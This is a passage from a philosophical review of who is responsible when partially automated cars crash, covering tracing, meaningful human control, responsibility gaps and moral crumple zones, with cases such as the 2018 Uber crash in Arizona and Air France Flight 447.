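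A driver needs more than a working brake pedal to be able to take control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, define ability as having the competence, skill and opportunity to take control, which includes perceiving the danger, choosing a response and carrying it out. They argue that a driver's responsibility should match her ability, so if using the automation has reduced that ability, some of the responsibility should shift to the automation or, in effect, to its manufacturer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, similarly recommend, for human oversight of AI in general, that designers support the knowledge and causal influence an overseer needs to be morally responsible.

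The simple rule therefore fails, because someone can have a manual mode without having time to use it. This objection doesn't refute the narrower rule that a supervisor is responsible if she could have prevented the crash. Cyr rejects the ability condition, which makes it possible to blame more of the supervisors who decide not to brake, but doesn't help with the more ordinary case of a supervisor who was looking elsewhere.

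### The earlier-fault argument

A supervisor who is reading the news when a pedestrian steps out may truthfully say that by the time she looked up, it was too late to stop the vehicle. The obvious reply is that she should not have been reading. Philosophers call this kind of argument tracing, because it traces responsibility for an outcome someone could not prevent back to an earlier choice they could have made differently.

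Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian he can't avoid because his reflexes are too impaired. He is still responsible, since he had control over whether to get drunk and could have been expected to know where it might lead. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains that theories like Fischer's often need to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice in this way, because a very drunk driver lacks the responsiveness to reasons that those theories require.

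The argument applies to the supervisor who chose to read the news. She controlled whether she read, and anyone can foresee what might happen if the person watching the road looks away. But she is to blame for failing to prevent the death only if her reading made a difference. If an attentive supervisor would also have had only half a second to react, she is to blame just for risking other people's lives.

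The person who can override may share the earlier fault with someone else. *What's my role?* (2024) analyses responsibility for the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It treats the safety driver as blameworthy for monitoring poorly and intervening late. But Uber had also failed to monitor the driver's awareness, because it underestimated how much less attention people pay to a machine they trust.

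A supervisor whose mind wanders is a harder case. Beckers and colleagues compare a driver who decides to read news articles with one who drifts into a daydream about a holiday. Participants blamed the two about equally, but the daydreamer never decided to stop watching, so it is unclear which earlier choice was the fault.

Murray, in *The Place of the Trace*, discusses a similar case, in which a ship's captain slips into a daydream on a familiar route and hits submerged rocks. She seems responsible, although she never chose to daydream. Murray argues that people have limited attention and allocate it according to how important and difficult they take each task to be. They can concentrate continuously or rely on their surroundings to draw their attention back. The captain may have given the route too little attention because knowing it made her overconfident. If so, her responsibility for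 the crash traces back to that allocation.

Matt King, whom Murray is answering, objects that this sort of explanation never reaches a starting point. If the captain was unaware of the risk when she began to relax, that lapse was negligent too and needs an earlier fault to explain it. Murray replies that people can be directly to blame for a lapse if they still had the capacity to notice the risk and did not use it. A man deciding whether to have another drink has that capacity, even if he has lost it by the time he crashes.

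This reply works better against a supervisor who stops concentrating after five minutes than against one who has been monitoring an uneventful road for an hour. Beckers and colleagues cite evidence that minds wander during monotonous tasks, that supervising automation is often monotonous, and that drivers may not notice their own vigilance declining. Unlike the drinker, the second supervisor may have lost her capacity by following the car manufacturer's instructions.

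Her accusers could trace her responsibility further back, to her decision to switch the system on, but this works only if she could have foreseen the result. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail this requirement. One of his examples is Jeff, who turns himself into a jerk at 15 to attract girls and many years later lays off employees with great cruelty. At 15, he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, argues that this reply does not remove the problem. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, the supervisor needed to foresee only that her attention would probably fail at some point.

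If she could foresee that her mind would wander, so could everyone else who supervises such a car for an hour. They all took the same chance, but for most of them nobody was in the road when their minds wandered. Switching the system on therefore does not set her apart, and the shared insurance that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose seems a better response than blaming her alone. Her case would be different if she had noticed her attention drifting, or the car had warned her, and she had carried on without a break.

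## The view that an override alone is not control

A supervisor whose mind has wandered still has a working brake pedal, but it would be odd to say she is controlling the car. A group of philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology argue that a brake pedal alone is never enough for control. They ask whether anyone has meaningful human control over the car, including its designers and the people who write traffic law.

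The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 wanted humans, not computers, to keep control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but they had no detailed account of what such control involved. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one and began to apply it to cars.

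### Why being in the loop is not enough

Engineers say that a person who has some part in an automated process is "in the loop". A Tesla supervisor is in the loop because she can brake, but according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she may still lack meaningful control. The parts of the process that she can influence may matter less than the parts she can't, such as what the cameras recognise. She may have too little information or too few options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even if her deliberate actions make a difference, she may be unable to respond properly under pressure, or may not know what the system can really do.

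Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity to hold someone responsible. The two philosophers warn that if a government declares the person in the loop responsible for whatever the machine does, but she lacks these things, blaming her may be unfair and courts may find the rule hard to enforce.

### Guidance control with a machine inside it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start their own account from guidance control, a concept Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza. Guidance control depends on a mechanism for deciding that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a mechanism inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include machines. If people act through a car that makes some of the decisions, its software is part of the mechanism, together with the driver, the controls and the people who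 designed them.

They defend this extension by citing philosophers who think that the human mind extends into tools. Their simpler example of a coin toss may be enough to support it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and can't blame the coin for it.

Guidance control does not require the power to do otherwise, so a car could in principle be under meaningful human control without an override. A car with an override could still lack that control if the system made up of the car and the people involved responds badly to reasons.

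### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The condition applies no matter how many devices and layers of software separate the humans from the effects.

To explain "responsive", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves and huskies apart. It was reliable only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Correct answers therefore don't show that a system is tracking the relevant features. A car that has stopped for every pedestrian so far might have been responding to marked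 crossings, and might not stop for someone who crosses elsewhere.

The system has to track facts as well as reasons. If a child were in the road, the car would have to detect the child and respond in the way people have reason to want.

The condition does not require success every time, so one crash does not prove that a car was out of control. How responsive a system must be, and to whose reasons, depends on its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Road design can help meet the condition, as can better software. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy it on roads where a separate lane keeps cyclists away.

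A system can also track bad reasons. The two philosophers describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, so it is under her control, and she is plainly to blame.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

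- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

Unlike the earlier-fault argument, which traces a driver's blame to his own earlier choice, this argument can also trace responsibility to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with collision avoidance systems, which pilots can override but normally defer to in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this check and is later locked in, his responsibility traces back to that neglect. If he was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to a designer who did not properly understand the system. Designers also have a duty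 to build systems that users can check.

The condition is partly meant to prevent crashes, since a person who understands the machine and expects to be held responsible for it has the knowledge and the motive to intervene early.

As worded, though, the condition covers understanding but not time. A driver could understand the car perfectly, accept the blame in advance and still have only half a second to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say elsewhere that designers must make sure people are capable of their tasks. A later version of the condition, in Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), includes this by requiring someone who is knowledgeable, capable and able to act. That brings tracing much closer to the ability condition.

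### A driver who overrates her car

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the theory to dual-mode vehicles and sketches how tracing could fail in them. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers know that their system sometimes misses a lorry crossing the road under a bright sky. The company's terms and conditions make the driver responsible for everything the car does, and she sincerely accepts them. But after months of smooth trips, she believes that the car will brake for anything as large as a lorry, and that she could take over instantly if it didn't.

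One day a lorry crosses ahead. She sees it with several seconds to spare and waits for the car to brake. By the time she realises that it won't, she is too close to stop, though her brake pedal has worked the whole time.

The engineers understand the system's limits but regard its behaviour on the road as the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that responsibility but does not understand the limits. The tracing condition fails because no one person does both. It had failed before the lorry appeared, and would have failed even if she had never crashed.

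She could have stopped the car, so she meets the ability condition, but a false belief about when she needed to use the override undermined her control. Whether that belief excuses her depends on whether she should have known better, which is harder to insist on when the company calls its system "Autopilot".

The wording of the condition causes a difficulty because it only requires people to be "in a position to understand". The engineers could easily have worked out that the public would blame them, and the driver could have read the manual more carefully, so on a generous reading both satisfy the condition and nothing is wrong. To get the intended result, the theory has to depend on what people actually understand, or at least on what others can reasonably expect them to understand.

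The arrangement would be repaired, without altering the brake pedal, if better training taught the driver what the car misses or if the engineers came to see the car's behaviour as their responsibility. A new liability law alone might not change how the engineers see it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that military commanders may not see a weapon's actions as their own, however strict their legal duty.

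### Michon's levels of control

Engineers and traffic psychologists already described control over a car using three levels, set out by John Michon (1985). Strategic control covers general plans, such as where to go and by what route. Tactical control covers manoeuvres, such as overtaking. Operational control covers steering, braking and accelerating. Decisions at the higher levels coordinate and limit those below.

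Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn this into a definition. They hold that an agent controls a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control only when the car no longer responds to any of them.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this definition is not demanding enough. A man who tells his car to take him home would count as controlling it just because it heads there, even if he has no idea how it decides when to brake. The definition also applies to software, which can have operational control of a car but can't be responsible for a death, so it leaves room for a responsibility gap. This criticism applies less to Michon himself, who was describing what drivers do, and they concede that it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control.

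### Ordering reasons by their closeness to the car's behaviour

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio keep Michon's idea of levels but apply it to reasons, and extend it beyond the driver. A car may turn right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, or because she plans an early night so as to work well the next day. They arrange such reasons on a "proximity scale", from those closest to the car's behaviour (proximal) to those furthest from it (distal).

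| Kind of reason, from proximal to distal | Example | Who typically has it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary intention | Steer right | Driver | Operational |
| Intended manoeuvre | Overtake a cyclist | Driver | Tactical |
| Plan | Get home safely | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Norm | Obey the speed limit | Lawmakers and regulators | None |
| Value | Protect human life | Society | None |

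Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones. For example, a plan to get home leads to a series of turns, lane changes and speed adjustments. The scale measures relative closeness, not elapsed time, so someone on Earth who steers a vehicle around a crater on Mars has a proximal intention even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

### How less human driving can mean more human control

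In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this would be enough to give a driver control of a conventional car, but not of one that drives itself part of the time.

The driver wanted to hand over the steering, but he also wanted to arrive alive. The Tesla failed to respond to this more distal reason in two ways. It first failed to detect that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road when he ignored its warnings. It then failed to detect the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped carrying out his plan to travel safely and the car could not reliably do so for him.

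Better sensors would narrow this gap, and so would a system that stops the car when the driver does not respond. Both add automation and leave the human with less driving to do, but they would make the car respond more reliably to what the driver wants overall. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore conclude that more automation can bring more meaningful human control. It does so only when it improves the car's response to human reasons.

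They illustrate this with two rules that a future car might follow. The car would respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it would respond to the most proximal.

Lucy dislikes automation and drives herself home in thick fog. The car lets her drive until it detects a wreck she can't see and swerves round it. She intended to drive straight on, but this intention conflicted with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with the automated system on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. The car disconnects his pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

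Lucy's case is persuasive because she would presumably thank the car afterwards. John's car prevents him from doing what he intends at that moment and from going home as planned, in favour of a legal duty to rescue. His car may be under more human control than an ordinary car, but much of that control belongs to lawmakers rather than to John. The surprising result therefore concerns control by humans in general and does not guarantee that the person in the driving seat will have more of it.

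Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they do not advocate cars like John's. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track, and that a different set of rules could give more weight to individual freedom. But then two people could agree on every fact about John's car and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

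Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason.

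Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their scale mainly in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks the system should track normative reasons instead. He draws on the theories of responsibility that underlie meaningful human control. A drug addict with an irresistible craving responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will produce one. She still lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

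Suppose a driver accelerates because she believes the street is clear, when a child is about to step out from behind a van. A car that tracked her motivating reason, the belief that the street is clear, would speed up and might hit the child. A car that tracked the normative reason, the child's presence, would brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that the car should brake because the driver also plans to arrive without hurting anyone. But people can be mistaken about their distal reasons as well as their proximal ones, so tracking distal reasons instead does not remove the problem.

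Veluwenkamp's correction raises a difficulty for consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Meaningful human control is supposed to identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. Its supporters rely partly on tracking for this, because they assume that the people whose reasons the car tracks are the people who control it. Tracking can identify those people only if different people have different reasons.

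Some reasons belong to particular people. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, his reason is what philosophers call agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. If he should visit her only because it would produce some happiness, his reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians and many other consequentialists believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the driver, the designer and the lawmaker have the same reasons, so a car that tracks one person's reasons also tracks the others', and tracking can't show which of them is responsible.

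Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Supporters could insist that some reasons are agent-relative, but would then have to reject a widely held family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of mind, but could then no longer rely on theories like Fischer's. He prefers the third reply, which is to use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible, and the tracking condition only to specify how the system should behave.

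His preferred reply takes little away from the original theory, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never specified whose reasons a system must track. It is a bigger problem for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who hoped their scale would help identify who is in control. Even people who reject consequentialism may need the reply. When a car brakes for a child, it responds to a reason that its driver and its designer surely both have, so the braking does not reveal which of them controls it. But the reply makes responsibility depend entirely on the tracing condition, and so on the loose phrase "in a position to understand".

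### Turning the theory into design requirements

Calvert tries to make the theory usable for any autonomous system by deriving nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare. Two of them are tracking and tracing. Others, such as redundancy (having a backup in case part of the system fails), go beyond the original theory.

His framework puts the machine and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the machine's surroundings. Regulators and society are further out. At each level, a designer asks who can influence the machine, how, and whether they have the knowledge and ability to do it. The designer also asks how control can improve once the machine is in use, for example through software updates, further training or the user's own experience. A designer who asked these questions about the driver who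 overrates her car would find that the engineers' knowledge never reaches her.

The framework is more like a checklist than a pass-or-fail test for cars. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing because designers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. Researchers are still working on how to measure meaningful human control.

Suryana's doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), makes more progress on tracking. Suryana interviewed 18 experts about what automated cars should consider and sorted their reasons into 13 categories. One question concerned a car whose passenger must get to an important meeting on time. The car comes up behind a slow cyclist, and the opposite lane is empty, but solid double lines forbid crossing into it. Suryana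 used the answers to derive a ranking that puts the cyclist's safety first. The ranking also treats obeying the rules as important, but it allows the car to cross the lines if strict obedience would undermine something more important. The proximity scale could not have produced this ranking by itself, because the traffic rule and the value of protecting life are both distal reasons.

Suryana then represented reasons as numbers in a supervisory program, which runs on top of the car's existing controller and scores how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of the people involved. The score for a reason falls as the behaviour departs from what that reason supports. If the fit drops below a threshold, the car plans a new path. A separate method compares possible paths by weighting each person's reasons, and penalises any weighting that ignores someone completely.

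These requirements can be tested, at least for overtaking a cyclist in a simulation. But Suryana chose the scoring formula for its clarity, not because experiments supported it. Someone also has to choose the weights and the threshold, and those choices are as much moral as technical. Suryana therefore does not think regulators could use the method yet.

The dissertation also tests whether researchers can detect meaningful human control in people's behaviour. Participants in a driving simulator used shared control, in which the human and the machine both applied force to the steering wheel continuously, and traded control, in which one or the other steered. They rated shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it. Their ratings of their own responsibility did not differ significantly between the two.

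Suryana had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements such as reaction time, but the main analysis confirmed only one. Participants were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the car pushed the wheel in conflicting ways. The measurements could give some evidence about tracking during particular events, but could not establish tracing. Feeling in control is also different from being in control, and most participants were students or academics.

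Interviews with Tesla drivers raise a similar problem. Drivers generally felt less safe when the car did something clearly dangerous, but not always when it failed to brake or change lanes as they expected. If Veluwenkamp is right that a car should track facts, a driver's impressions are weak evidence when the driver has missed a danger.

Suryana concludes that neither Autopilot nor the test version of Full Self-Driving was fully under meaningful human control. Drivers reported needless braking, missed hazards and trouble with bad weather and faded lane markings, all of which count against tracking. The evidence on tracing is more mixed. Drivers accepted that they were responsible, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. But many were less prepared to intervene when they trusted the system, especially on motorways, and some put weights on the steering wheel so the car would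 detect a hand.

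## The view that the human supervisor is blamed unfairly

A driver can sincerely accept responsibility for everything her car does and still receive blame she doesn't deserve. Some of her defenders think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, so blaming her is a mistake. Others think that much of the blame belongs to people elsewhere, and that she receives it because she was the nearest human.

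### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the first explanation. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternative actions. Matthias takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, although Fischer denies that responsibility requires alternatives.
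2. With ordinary machines, someone usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which puts the operator in control as long as the machine behaves as described. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. The makers of a learning machine lose this control. Engineers can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. If it keeps learning in use, it does so by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works.
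4. In a growing number of cases, no human can supervise the machine either. It may have better information than the supervisor, or handle too many variables too fast.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Learning machines will therefore continue to cause some harms that nobody had enough control over to be responsible for. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

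For a dual-control car, the fourth premise matters most. Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's decisions and take responsibility for them. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he rejects the remedy because nobody would need the program if an expert were available. That reason doesn't apply to a supervised car, which has a licensed driver in it by design. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether she can supervise the car, which she probably can if she has ten seconds to brake but can't if she has half a second.

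The third premise is too weak to support Matthias's conclusion. A manufacturer that can't predict a particular crash may still know roughly how often its cars will crash. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics are no guarantee against errors, and so don't help settle who is responsible. But people are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general terms. Dan, the drunk driver, had no idea whom he would hit. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, so his own view still allows manufacturers to be blamed for a good deal.

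### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) focuses more on who gets blamed than on whether anyone deserves it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had only limited control over it. The blame falls on the nearest human, which protects the system.

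One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without those readings, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled back on his control stick and raised the nose, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

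The airliner had dual controls, but neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with them. At one point, one was pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew it. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

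French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they received from the aircraft. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but they do not certify the interaction between the two. So when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

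These pilots were less helpless than a supervisor with half a second to react. Elish accepts that they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. The case therefore supports the modest conclusion that the pilots may have deserved some of the blame, but also took some that belonged to the manufacturer and to an industry that had given the junior pilots little practice at flying by hand.

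Some automated systems fail without creating a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident. The operators in her main cases also knew that something was wrong, so they seemed able to act.

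Elish expects crumple zones in supervised cars too, because a fatal crash in one is likely to be sudden and public, with a human behind the wheel. But her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their headlines, which can show how a crumple zone forms but not how common crumple zones are.

### Blaming nobody and blaming the wrong person

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can fairly be blamed, while a moral crumple zone occurs when people blame someone more than they deserve. A crash can involve either problem, both or neither.

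| The crash | Responsibility gap? | Moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor had half a second, the makers took every reasonable care, and people treat the death as an accident | Yes | No |
| The supervisor had half a second, the makers took every reasonable care, and people blame the supervisor | Yes | Yes |
| The supervisor had half a second, the makers ignored a known fault, and people blame the supervisor | No | Yes |
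| The supervisor had ten seconds but was reading the news, the makers took every reasonable care, and people blame the supervisor | No | No |

Elish thinks human operators may absorb responsibility when there is a gap in accountability. But the supervisor can also take the blame for a death that was plainly somebody else's fault. The second case is arguably worse, because blaming her helps the makers escape blame.

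### Which gap an override produces

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems:

- A culpability gap is the kind that Matthias describes, in which nobody deserves the blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to each other why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
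- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation for what public bodies decide.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design, control or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

An active responsibility gap can exist before anything goes wrong, and giving the driver an override can help create one. For example, a car's engineers may rely on the driver to catch its mistakes, while the driver overrates the car and doesn't know what it misses.

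If a car kills someone and its supervisor had only half a second to brake, there is a culpability gap unless someone else, such as the manufacturer, was at fault. The supervisor can explain what she did but probably not why the car failed to stop, so moral accountability is also weakened. A public accountability gap arises only if a public body can't explain its own part, such as its decision to allow the car on the road.

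These gaps arise when the human has an override and doesn't use it in time. If she does use it and steers into a pedestrian, she obviously caused the death, so a culpability gap is much less likely. If the machine overrides her and steers into a pedestrian, she may have had no chance to resist and no idea why the wheel moved.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. An automated car involves even more people and organisations, since its behaviour may depend on several software companies, a standards agency and data from other people's driving. It could therefore produce a gap even if it learned nothing on the road.

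### The case against responsibility gaps

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption, shared by pessimists and optimists, that AI creates a responsibility gap. The most pessimistic writers want to scale back or halt the use of AI because of the gap, while the optimists hope to bridge it.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur. He counts a case as a gap only if the system's autonomy is why nobody is responsible. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame for her negligence.

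People who believe in responsibility gaps therefore hold a very implausible view if they think a machine's autonomy excuses even careless or malicious people. If they think it excuses only careful people, they must describe behaviour that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks nobody has done this.

The example of a supervisor who has half a second to react doesn't obviously meet Königs's challenge. If she was attentive and the makers were careful, nobody is to blame for the death, but the same is true when the brakes of a well-maintained conventional car fail in freak circumstances. Believers in responsibility gaps could reply that the automated car did something for which a human driver would be to blame, such as running a stop sign. According to Königs, this is roughly how Johannes Himmelreich defines such gaps. Königs objects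 that whether the human would be to blame depends on the details of the case. A driver who ran the stop sign during an unforeseeable seizure would not be to blame.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "gap" means. Königs reports that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, who also deny that gaps emerge, speak of a gap only where it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible. Where it isn't, they don't count the absence of anyone to blame as a gap. Veluwenkamp goes further in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) and argues that the current concept is defective and that philosophers should replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

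Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility gaps do any harm in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will have less incentive to make a system safe. Königs thinks this worry is exaggerated. His example of the negligent engineer suggests why, since people who can still be blamed for carelessness have a reason to be careful.

But someone has to decide what counts as careful. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, two philosophers who downplay the gap, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept autonomous machines on similar terms, if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone.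 They draw a comparison with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on other doctors' opinions.

The sceptics are probably right that responsibility gaps are rarer than Matthias feared, because there is no gap if someone was careless in designing or using the car. But this does little to protect the supervisor from unfair blame, since people can go on blaming her even when a careless engineer is the one at fault.

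### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people. By "responsible" he means answerable, so that others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

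Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would disrespect the parents if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if he can say only that he did his best.

Kiener then describes Carol, who designs a car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but doesn't remove it. The car's testers, regulators and safety consultants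 may be answerable as well.

When many people share responsibility, it is impractical to hold them all to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Because the supervisor is the easiest person to single out, a moral crumple zone can form.

Dan did something to his car, whereas a supervisor may only fail to brake. Kiener requires a causal contribution for answerability and sets aside the difficulties about omissions, so it is less clear that the supervisor is answerable, although she may have contributed by switching the system on. People can also be answerable without being culpable, so a crash could leave a dozen people owing an explanation and none deserving blame. Kiener doubts that this would matter. If everyone gave the victims honest answers, and people were blamed only when their answers revealed a fault, he thinks it is unclear why anyone would need more blame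 than that.

### Who should answer instead

The most obvious candidate for blame is the company that made the car, because it decides how the car behaves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, is to blame for what follows. They are less sure about the developers, who have less power over such decisions. Matthias makes the main argument against blaming the company, which is that even a careful one can't foresee every error.

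The law could instead make the company compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so that they would not have to prove negligence. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that this gives much incentive to a company that can easily afford to pay, and liability does not address risky behaviour that happens to harm nobody.

A company that operates a car chooses where to run it and who sits in the driver's seat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber was partly to blame for the fatal crash in Arizona because it chose to test unfinished technology on a public road. This argument does much less to excuse someone who supervises her own car, because she is also its operator and the operator's responsibility is hers.

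Regulators decide whether such cars may use the roads, and they owe the public an explanation of their decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also assign some of the blame for the Arizona crash to the state's authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. But regulators are only indirectly connected to any particular crash, and they often depend on engineers for the facts.

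A common fund would pay victims without anyone being blamed. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and everyone bears the loss. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's shared insurance follows the same idea. A fund protects the supervisor from ruin, but it doesn't help the victim's family learn why the car failed to stop, and it gives nobody much reason to prevent the next crash.

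These proposals are compatible. A fund could pay the family at once while an inquiry asks the maker, the operator and the regulator to explain themselves, and any of them who had been careless could then be blamed. The inquiry would still have to choose whom to question first, which is a small version of Kiener's dilemma.

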